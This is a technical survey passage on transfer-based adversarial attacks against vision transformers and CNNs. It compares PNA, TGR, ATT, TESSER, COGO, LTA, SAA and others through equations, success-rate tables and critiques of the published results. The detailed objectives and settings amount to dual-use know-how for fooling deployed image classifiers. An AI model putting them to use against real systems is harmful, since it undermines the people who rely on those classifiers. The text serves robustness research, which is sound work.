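Pay No Attention, or PNA, comes from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, the 2021 paper that also introduced PatchOut. It changes how a ViT surrogate computes its gradient. One attention head turns its input tokens $Z$ into

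$$Z'=A\,Z\,W^V ,$$

where $W^V$ produces the value vectors and the attention weights $A$ also depend on $Z$. A small change to the tokens therefore has two effects:

$$dZ'=A\,(dZ)\,W^V+(dA)\,Z\,W^V .$$

The left-hand term is the change in the information the head mixes, and the right-hand term is the change in how the head mixes it. PNA removes the right-hand term during backpropagation by treating $A$ as fixed, which doesn't change the surrogate's predictions.

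An example of an attention head with two patches shows how this might reduce overfitting. Let the head's output be $o=a v_1+(1-a)v_2$, with $a=0.8$, $v_1=1$ and $v_2=3$, and suppose the attack needs to raise $o$. Brightening patch 1 by one small unit raises $v_1$ by one unit, which adds 0.8 to $o$. If it also raises the patch's attention score by five such units, the softmax raises $a$ by $5\times0.8\times0.2=0.8$. This shifts weight to the smaller value and changes $o$ by $0.8\times(1-3)=-1.6$. The total effect is −0.8, so an ordinary attack darkens the patch.

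Suppose another network has the same values and weights, but its attention score rises by only one unit. The total effect there is $0.8-0.32=+0.48$, so darkening the patch weakens the attack on that network. PNA uses only the 0.8 and brightens the patch, which strengthens the attack on the other network but weakens it on the surrogate. This helps transfer only if the values are more similar across networks than the changes in attention weights are, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A CNN has no attention weights. Its filters mix positions with fixed weights, much as a ViT does once PNA has fixed $A$.

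PNA does not steer the perturbation away from attended patches; its name refers to a path through the network. The term it keeps still contains $A$, so a patch with a large attention weight receives a large share of the gradient. The pixels the attack changes most could therefore be the ones that an attention map highlights.

### How much PNA and PatchOut help

The researchers divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups and blocked the attention gradient in every combination of groups. Success on other transformers was lowest with all the attention gradients, at 29.9%, and highest with none, at 42.5%. Their main ablation gives a baseline of 27.0% instead of 29.9%, without explaining the difference. It also tests PatchOut's random patches and a term that rewards a perturbation for being large. These are its average success rates in percent:

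| Added to I-FGSM on ViT-B/16 | Transformers | Standard CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 |
| Size term | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| Size term and PatchOut | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Size term and PNA | 49.7 | 22.4 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 |

PNA helped more than any other single part on both families. PatchOut raised success on CNNs by only 2 points by itself, but by 14 when added to the other two. The size term may explain this. The full objective is

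$$\max_\delta\; J\big(x+M\odot\delta,\,y\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

where $M$ here marks the patches chosen for the current step. A skipped patch receives no gradient from the classification loss, so under PatchOut alone it stays still. The size term gives it a gradient of $\lambda\delta/\|\delta\|_2$, which has the same sign as its existing perturbation. With a sign step, the patch then moves a full step further in the direction it was already going. PatchOut can therefore vary what the surrogate sees without leaving much of the budget unused.

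The paper also suggests that PNA works by reducing interactions between patches, because an earlier study of CNNs linked strong interactions within a perturbation to poor transfer. Its results give this little support. IR, the attack from that earlier study, penalizes such interactions directly, yet averaged 14.5% on the four standard CNNs, compared with 14.2% for the plain iterative attack. The settings for IR came from work on CNN surrogates, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

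Later tests disagree about how much PNA improves transfer. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, used momentum with four transformer surrogates and a budget of 16/255, and found that PNA raised average success on four CNNs from 36.4% to 49.4%. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, with a budget of 8/255 and a partly different set of models, average success rose only from 28.7% to 31.1%. With CaiT, a deep transformer, as the surrogate, the first study found a gain of more than 8 percentage points, while the second found almost no gain (26.9% to 27.0%).

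### Several classifiers inside one ViT

An ordinary attack on a ViT raises the loss only at the class token after the last layer. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) took the class token after every layer and passed each through the same final classifier. This "self-ensemble" turns a 12-layer ViT into 12 classifiers. The attack raises the loss of all of them together, so the perturbation has to disturb information at many depths.

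The class tokens from the first six layers of DeiT are almost useless to the final classifier, which was not trained on them. The researchers therefore added a small module after each layer and trained these modules for one pass through the ImageNet training set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Each module adjusts the class token and adds a summary of the patch tokens.

With DeiT-B as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the momentum attack fooled ResNet-152 44.7% of the time. The self-ensemble raised this to 54.3%, and the added modules raised it to 70.2%. With DeiT-Tiny as the surrogate, the self-ensemble alone left the success rate at 45.6%, and the modules raised it to 54.0%. Under the momentum attack alone, DeiT-B was no better a surrogate than DeiT-Tiny, which has one seventeenth as many parameters. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the weak transfer from large ViTs is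 due to the attack, not to the features these models learn.

The gain from the modules is harder to interpret, because each contains a convolutional block that processes the patch tokens on their grid. The modules might help against CNNs by making the surrogate's later computations more like a CNN's. A version without convolutions would test this. The modules also raised attack success on several transformers, so this resemblance can't be the only reason they help.

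The method depends on the network having class tokens throughout. In the PNA tests, which included surrogates with few or no class tokens, the self-ensemble without the trained modules averaged 15.0% on standard CNNs, less than one percentage point above the plain iterative attack.

### Damping extreme token gradients

PNA removes one kind of gradient completely. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead removed the most extreme gradients throughout the network. They argue that these tend to come from features specific to the surrogate. If four tokens contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.9 to one pixel's gradient, the total is −0.3. Removing the last contribution changes the total to 0.6, which reverses the direction in which the pixel moves.

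Their method, TGR, ranks the tokens separately in each channel and sets the gradients of the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens to zero, both where a layer computes its queries, keys and values and in the fully connected part. In the attention matrix, it clears the whole row and column of each extreme entry. TGR also multiplies the gradients in each of these modules by a constant. Because a skip connection runs around each module, a constant below one gives that direct path more influence, whereas scaling the whole gradient would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. Zhang and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier attack of 8.8 points on transformers and 6.2 on CNNs.

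Ming and colleagues object to TGR on the grounds that a large gradient may also mark a feature that every network uses. Their attack, ATT, roughly halves the largest token gradients instead of deleting them, and adjusts the reduction to keep the spread of gradients similar from one layer to the next. It cuts off the attention gradient only in deep layers, where they expect attention to be most specific to the model.

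The next table shows the average success rates, in percent, of these attacks when transferred to four CNNs (three Inception networks and a ResNet-152) at 16/255. All the attacks use momentum. VMI is the variant that corrects each pixel gradient with gradients from nearby images. TESSER is the 2025 attack by Guesmi and Shafique, who took the other attacks' results from Ming and colleagues. The last column averages over the surrogates ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S and Visformer-S.

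| Attack | From ViT-B/16 | From four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| VMI | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| PNA | 38.8 | 49.4 |
| TGR | 42.7 | 56.7 |
| ATT | 49.8 | 67.6 |
| TESSER | 58.8 | 74.4 |

VMI does not modify the attention layers, yet it did better than PNA when ViT-B/16 was the source model and nearly as well on average. Much of PNA's benefit may therefore come from making the gradient less erratic, which an attacker can do in other ways.

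An ablation of ATT supports the same conclusion. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, changing only the attention gradients raised the attack success rate on CNNs from 29.1% to 43.3%. Changing only the gradients of the fully connected parts raised it to 39.5%, although these parts process each token separately. Changing the gradients of all three modules raised it to 54.1%. The partial versions probably also include ATT's method of selecting patches, which would account for a few points of each gain. Attention gradients seem to contribute to overfitting, but other gradients in a ViT contribute nearly as much. In Visformer-S, a shallow transformer with convolutions, cutting off the deep attention gradients did not help.

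### Two attacks from 2025

TESSER blurs the image, rescales token gradients, and keeps ATT's weakening of attention gradients in deep layers. Its abstract gives a 10.9-point advantage over ATT on CNNs, but the difference in its tables is 6.8 points.

Guesmi and Shafique report an ablation in which success on CNNs rises from 29.1% to 74.4% when they rescale token gradients in all three modules. The two figures are not comparable, because the 74.4% is an average over four surrogates, while the 29.1% is identical to the baseline that Ming and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16 alone. TESSER reached 58.8% from ViT-B/16, a gain of about 30 points rather than 45, and that gain also includes the effects of the blur and the other changes.

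COGO, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, amplifies the image's strongest frequencies, which are mostly low, before the surrogate processes it. During backpropagation, it weakens gradient channels that largely duplicate one another. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, COGO's average success rate on four CNNs was 57.0%, compared with 47.0% for ATT, 42.1% for TGR and 53.5% for GNS-HFA, an attack that rescales gradients and randomly varies high frequencies.

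In COGO's ablation, the frequency change alone raised the attack success rate on CNNs from 30.5% to 56.2%, and weakening the gradients alone raised it to 45.9%. Using both raised it to 63.7%. The frequency change appears to matter more, but that step also adds random noise and a mask, so the gain may not come from changing the frequencies.

COGO has a separate rule for surrogates with a distillation token, which learns from a teacher network. The rule is supposed to limit that token's influence by multiplying its gradient by

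$$c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|G_{\text{extra}}\|_2}{\|G_{\text{main}}\|_2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $G_{\text{extra}}$ is the distillation token's gradient and $G_{\text{main}}$ is that of the main tokens. The ratio is never negative, so $c$ is always at least 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the distillation token's gradient grows. As published, the rule reduces this gradient least when it dominates.

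### Choosing patches while weakening attention gradients

ATT weakens attention gradients but still favours attended regions. Its version of PatchOut uses a map similar to Grad-CAM to drop less important patches more often, and it drops more patches as the attack goes on. Combined with the rest of ATT, this version fooled the four CNNs 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.5% for ordinary PatchOut. It did better than ordinary PatchOut with all four surrogates.

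This is one of the few direct comparisons between patches chosen with a map and patches chosen at random, and the map gave better results. But the two versions also differ in how the number of dropped patches changes over time. Ming and colleagues say that PatchOut drops 130 of the 196 patches, whereas the original attack keeps 130. If they ran it as they describe, the random version had only 66 patches to work with at each step and was weaker than it should have been.

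The results of ATT and NAMEA are compatible, since neither attack gains by leaving the attended area unperturbed. ATT tends to keep attended patches in the perturbation, and NAMEA perturbs them throughout while adding a gradient from outside the attended area.

TESSER is also supposed to favour important tokens. It measures a token's importance by the length of its feature vector, rescaled to a number $\hat\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the token's gradient by

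$$s_i=\gamma+\lambda(1-\hat\alpha_i).$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the most important token gets a factor of 0.5 and the least important one gets 0.9. For any positive $\lambda$, the formula does the opposite of what Guesmi and Shafique describe. If their code follows the formula, TESSER achieved its high transfer to CNNs while giving more weight to the tokens it scores as less important. Running the attack with $\lambda$ positive, negative and zero would show whether favoring important tokens raises transfer, lowers it or makes no difference.

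## Gains in cross-architecture transfer without attention maps

An attack that uses an attention map may transfer well for some other reason, so results from attacks without maps help show what a map adds. FPA, which swaps neighbouring features inside a ResNet-50, raised success on transformers by about 21 percentage points, and Season's frequency split raised it on ViT-B/16 by about 5 points. Other attacks without attention maps have made larger gains.

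### Searching in a latent space

Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), which Shaar and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. The attack encodes the image as a latent $z$, then adjusts $z$ so that the decoded image $D(z)$ raises the surrogate's loss:

$$\max_z\;\mathbb E_\tau\big[J(\tau(D(z)),y)\big]-10\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

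Here $\tau$ is a random resize and crop, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The attack takes 150 steps and blurs the change to the latent every ten steps. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the latent into smooth changes in the image, so the perturbation is mostly low-frequency.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled four transformers (ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T) 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for BFA, the best of seven rival attacks. On four other CNNs, LTA averaged 90.9%, below P2FA's 94.5%. This fits the frequency explanation, which would predict that a smoother perturbation helps only against transformers.

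However, LTA's perturbations were also larger. If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, PSNR can't fall below 24.05 decibels, yet LTA's images averaged 22.26. That corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, compared with 11.5/255 for BFA. The penalty in the objective is too weak to enforce the limit. Even if every change exceeded the limit by 16/255, the penalty would be only 0.63, whereas the classification loss is 6.9 when the correct label has a probability of 0.001. Average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when the nominal limit was changed from 4/255 to 32/255.

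With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA fooled the same transformers 97.2% of the time, but its typical perturbation was about 29/255. Shaar and colleagues attribute the high fooling rate to VGG's simple, generic features. The larger perturbations could also explain it.

The size of the changes doesn't fully explain LTA's success, because DiffAttack's typical change was about 17/255 and it fooled the four transformers only 41.9% of the time. DiffAttack works with the same kind of latent, but its objective includes an attention map. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* describes a loss that lowers the variance of Stable Diffusion's attention map for the object's name, so that attention spreads evenly over the image. DiffAttack also tries to preserve the image's structure, which may have reduced its success, so the comparison doesn't show that the attention loss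 did harm. In Shaar and colleagues' example, LTA's changes fell mostly on the object, although LTA uses no attention map to direct them there.

### Fine-tuning the surrogate to agree with another network

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment*, changed the surrogate's weights before attacking it. Their method, SAA, fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with a second network, the witness. For a surrogate $s$ and a witness $w$, the loss on an image is

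$$L(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_s(x),f_w(x)\big)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}\big(z_s^{q}(x),\,\hat y_w^{q}(x)\big).$$

The left-hand term measures the difference between the networks' predictions for the whole image. The sum compares their predictions at each of $N$ positions, where $\hat y_w^q$ is the class that scores highest based on the witness's features at position $q$. SAA adds a similar loss, with a small weight, on adversarial examples that push the surrogate's predictions away from the witness's. Fine-tuning takes one pass through the training data, after which any gradient attack can use the surrogate.

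The table shows average success rates for the momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images, in percent.

| Witness | ResNet-50 to four transformers | ViT-B to six CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 45.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.1 | 82.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.1 | 89.5 |
| ViT-B | 47.1 | 54.1 |
| Swin-B | 41.2 | 75.2 |

(Some averages include the witness as a target.)

The gains are large in both directions. For a ViT-B surrogate, a CNN witness helped far more than a copy of ViT-B, as Chen and colleagues expected. Their explanation fits the results for a ResNet-50 surrogate less well, because DenseNet-121, another CNN, was a better witness than either transformer. It raised success on ViT-B to 30.5%, compared with 24.3% when ViT-B was the witness. Evidently, a CNN surrogate doesn't have to imitate a transformer for its adversarial images to transfer better to transformers.

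Success on transformers also rose by 14 points when a ResNet-50 used a copy of itself as the witness, although the copy provided no information about other architectures. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples may account for much of this gain, since adversarially trained CNNs were better surrogates for ViTs in tests by Awad and colleagues. The ablation with a ViT-B witness also supports this explanation. Removing the adversarial examples lowered success on transformers from 47.1% to 34.1%, while removing the comparison by position lowered it only to 44.9%.

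SAA's benefit also depends on the attack. When Chen and colleagues combined momentum with random frequency changes, resizing and gradient smoothing, images made with the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the transformers 79.0% of the time, compared with 78.6% for images made with the version aligned with ViT-B. Alignment still raised the success rate on CNNs other than the surrogate by about four percentage points.

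Alignment changed the surrogate's attention maps even though the loss doesn't use them. In the examples Chen and colleagues show, the Grad-CAM maps of the aligned ResNet-50 cover more of the object and look more like ViT-B's.

### Randomizing transformers

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from four surrogate transformers and makes three randomized versions of each. One version has random attention heads switched off, another has its attention weights multiplied by random factors, and the third has shuffled features mixed into its fully connected layers. The method searches for how much randomness to use by attacking each altered model and testing the resulting images on the other three surrogates. The attack then raises the loss of all 12 versions together, giving more weight to surrogates whose loss is low.

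The attack fooled seven CNNs, three of them adversarially trained, 88.3% of the time on average over four base attacks. The test used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. With momentum as the base attack, the average on the four CNNs without adversarial training was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for SVRE, the best earlier ensemble method. The results table also has an eighth column, for the hybrid MobileViT-v2, but its values equal the average of the other seven columns in every row.

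Some of this lead comes from step size, which Cao and colleagues tripled for their own attack but not for the attacks they compared it with. In their ablation, larger steps alone raised the plain ensemble's success on CNNs from 48.1% to 65.5%. Adding randomized versions of the surrogates raised it further, to 88.1%.

A single transformer can come close to this. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb attention scores, swap attention patterns between heads, and add extra tokens trained to make the surrogate more robust, among other changes. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, their attack fooled four CNNs 84.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the momentum attack. In a separate test of the attention scores, moderate disturbance improved transfer and heavy disturbance reduced it. The disturbance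 sets some scores to zero before the softmax, so those patches still receive attention, and a patch whose score was negative receives more. The improvement from partly random attention is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack must follow the surrogate's attention closely.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, introduced MIG in 2023. At each step it estimates the integrated gradient

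$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx x_i\cdot\frac1{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{20}x\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

adds momentum and follows the signs. Strictly speaking, this is an attribution map, but one with a sign for every pixel value, which the factor $x_i$ doesn't change.

In a test on 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial images made with MIG on three CNNs fooled five transformers 56.9% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% for the momentum attack. Images made on DeiT-B fooled three CNNs 81.2% of the time with MIG and 51.1% with the momentum attack. However, MIG computes 20 gradients per step, so it used 20 times as many as the momentum attack.

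Ma and colleagues credit integrated gradients with finding regions that matter to both families. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, because $\tfrac{k}{20}x$ is a darker copy of the image. This makes MIG very similar to the brightness-scaling attack SI, which is not designed to find important regions. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the two attacks gave almost identical results with ResNet-50 as the source model: 24.8% and 24.5% on ViT, 44.3% and 43.5% on Swin, and 52.1% for both on Inception v3. Averaged over all the models and defences tested, MIG ranked 13th of 27 gradient-based attacks.

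### The results side by side

The next table adds attacks that use attention maps. ATA is the 2020 Grad-CAM attack by Wu, Su and colleagues. ANA trains a small network with masking to make the surrogate focus on critical regions. Results marked "Benchmark" come from Wang and colleagues, whose transformer targets are ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

| Attack | Attention map | Surrogate | Targets | Budget | Images | Success (%) | Gain in points |
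|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | no | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | 16/255, not enforced | 1,000 | 86.5 | 13.7 over BFA |
| SAA, DenseNet-121 witness | no | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | 16/255 | 1,000 | 60.1 | 31.1 over momentum |
| SAA, ResNet-50 witness | no | ViT-B | 5 unseen CNNs | 16/255 | 1,000 | 83.0 | 36.2 over momentum |
| ViT-EnsembleAttack | no | 4 transformers | 4 CNNs | 16/255 | 1,000 | 94.6 | 7.7 over SVRE |
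| MIG, original study | no | 3 CNNs, separately | 5 transformers | 16/255 | 5,000 | 56.9 | 30.6 over momentum |
| MIG, benchmark | no | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | 16/255 | 1,000 | 38.5 | 15.7 over momentum |
| OPS, benchmark | no | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | 16/255 | 1,000 | 94.8 | 72.0 over momentum |
| ATA, benchmark | yes | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | 16/255 | 1,000 | 12.4 | 0.0 over I-FGSM |
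| ANA, benchmark | yes | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | 16/255 | 1,000 | 22.1 | −0.7 over momentum |
| DiffAttack, benchmark | yes | ResNet-50 | 4 transformers | no fixed limit | 1,000 | 41.7 | 18.8 over momentum |
| JAD | yes | ResNet-50, plus VGG-16 and ViT-B in training | 3 transformers | 16/255, on the latent | probably 38 | 91.2 | 13.4 over best rival |

The benchmark rows are directly comparable, except that DiffAttack has no fixed perturbation budget. LTA's row is fairly comparable to them, because its targets are similar and the attacks that both studies ran from ResNet-50 had similar success rates on ViT-B/16. Despite its larger perturbations, LTA scores below OPS, which Shaar and colleagues did not test.

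The gains in the last column are comparable only when the baseline is the same. LTA's gain of 13.7 points over BFA is harder to achieve than SAA's 31.1 over momentum, since BFA already succeeded 72.8% of the time. SAA's targets also include MobileViT, a hybrid that is easier to fool than ViT-B. The ViT-to-CNN rows show transfer in the opposite direction, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* used four surrogates. JAD's score can't be compared with any single-surrogate row because Li and colleagues trained its generator on a CNN and a ViT. NAMEA is missing from the table because its surrogates also came from both families, and its perturbation budget was only 8/255.

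ATA's benchmark results are the most direct evidence on a map-based loss. Its success rate was within 1.5 points of plain I-FGSM on each of the seven target models. The guidance weight may have been too low to change the perturbation much, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-tuned version could do. The benchmark normally adds momentum to attacks that use a new loss. If it did so for ATA, the attention term cancelled the benefit of momentum.

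For ViT surrogates, the benchmark includes ATT, which uses a map to choose patches, and an attack by Liu and colleagues, which uses no map. ATT fooled the four CNNs 70.1% of the time, and the attack by Liu and colleagues fooled them 84.3% of the time. The two attacks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether ATT's map helped.

### A controlled test of attention guidance

A fair test would run the same attack with the real attention map, with a shuffled map, with a centred blob and with no map. The shuffled map would have the real map's values in random patches. The blob would have the same values arranged by distance from the centre, with the highest in the middle. The three maps would then differ only in the location of their values.

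If the surrogate's real attention map outperformed the shuffled one, the location of the perturbation would matter. If it also outperformed the centered blob, the map would contain useful information beyond photographers' tendency to center objects. If the shuffled map outperformed using no map, that gain would come from restricting or varying the perturbation, regardless of location.

All versions would need the same surrogates, such as ResNet-50 alone, ViT-B/16 alone and the two together. They would also need the same pixel budget, enforced on the saved image files, and the same number of gradient computations, including those spent on the map. The researchers would tune the guidance weight separately for each map, using models outside the final targets, because a weight tuned only for the real map would put the other two at a disadvantage. An attack that trains a generator would need several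 training runs per version.

The targets should include CNNs and transformers not closely related to the surrogates, which rules out DeiT when ViT-B/16 is a surrogate. A thousand images would be enough to detect moderate effects, because every version attacks the same ones. If two versions gave different outcomes on 100 of the images, a difference of about two percentage points in success rate would be unlikely to arise by chance.

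None of the studies above ran all four versions, but some ran parts of the test. In AMGAA and ATT, choosing patches with a map beat choosing them at random by about four points, but both comparisons changed something besides the location of the patches.

Two attacks in the benchmark, LPM and MaskBlock, allow a rough comparison between a mask fitted to the image and one that ignores it. LPM searches for a mask that hides regions on which the surrogate relies too specifically, while MaskBlock hides blocks in a fixed pattern. Both apply their masks when computing the surrogate's gradient, and both run on top of the momentum attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LPM fooled the four transformers 25.7% of the time and MaskBlock 28.3%. On three CNNs, the rates were 51.3% and 55.3%. The fitted mask had no advantage, although the two attacks also differ in how they combine gradients from the masked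 images.
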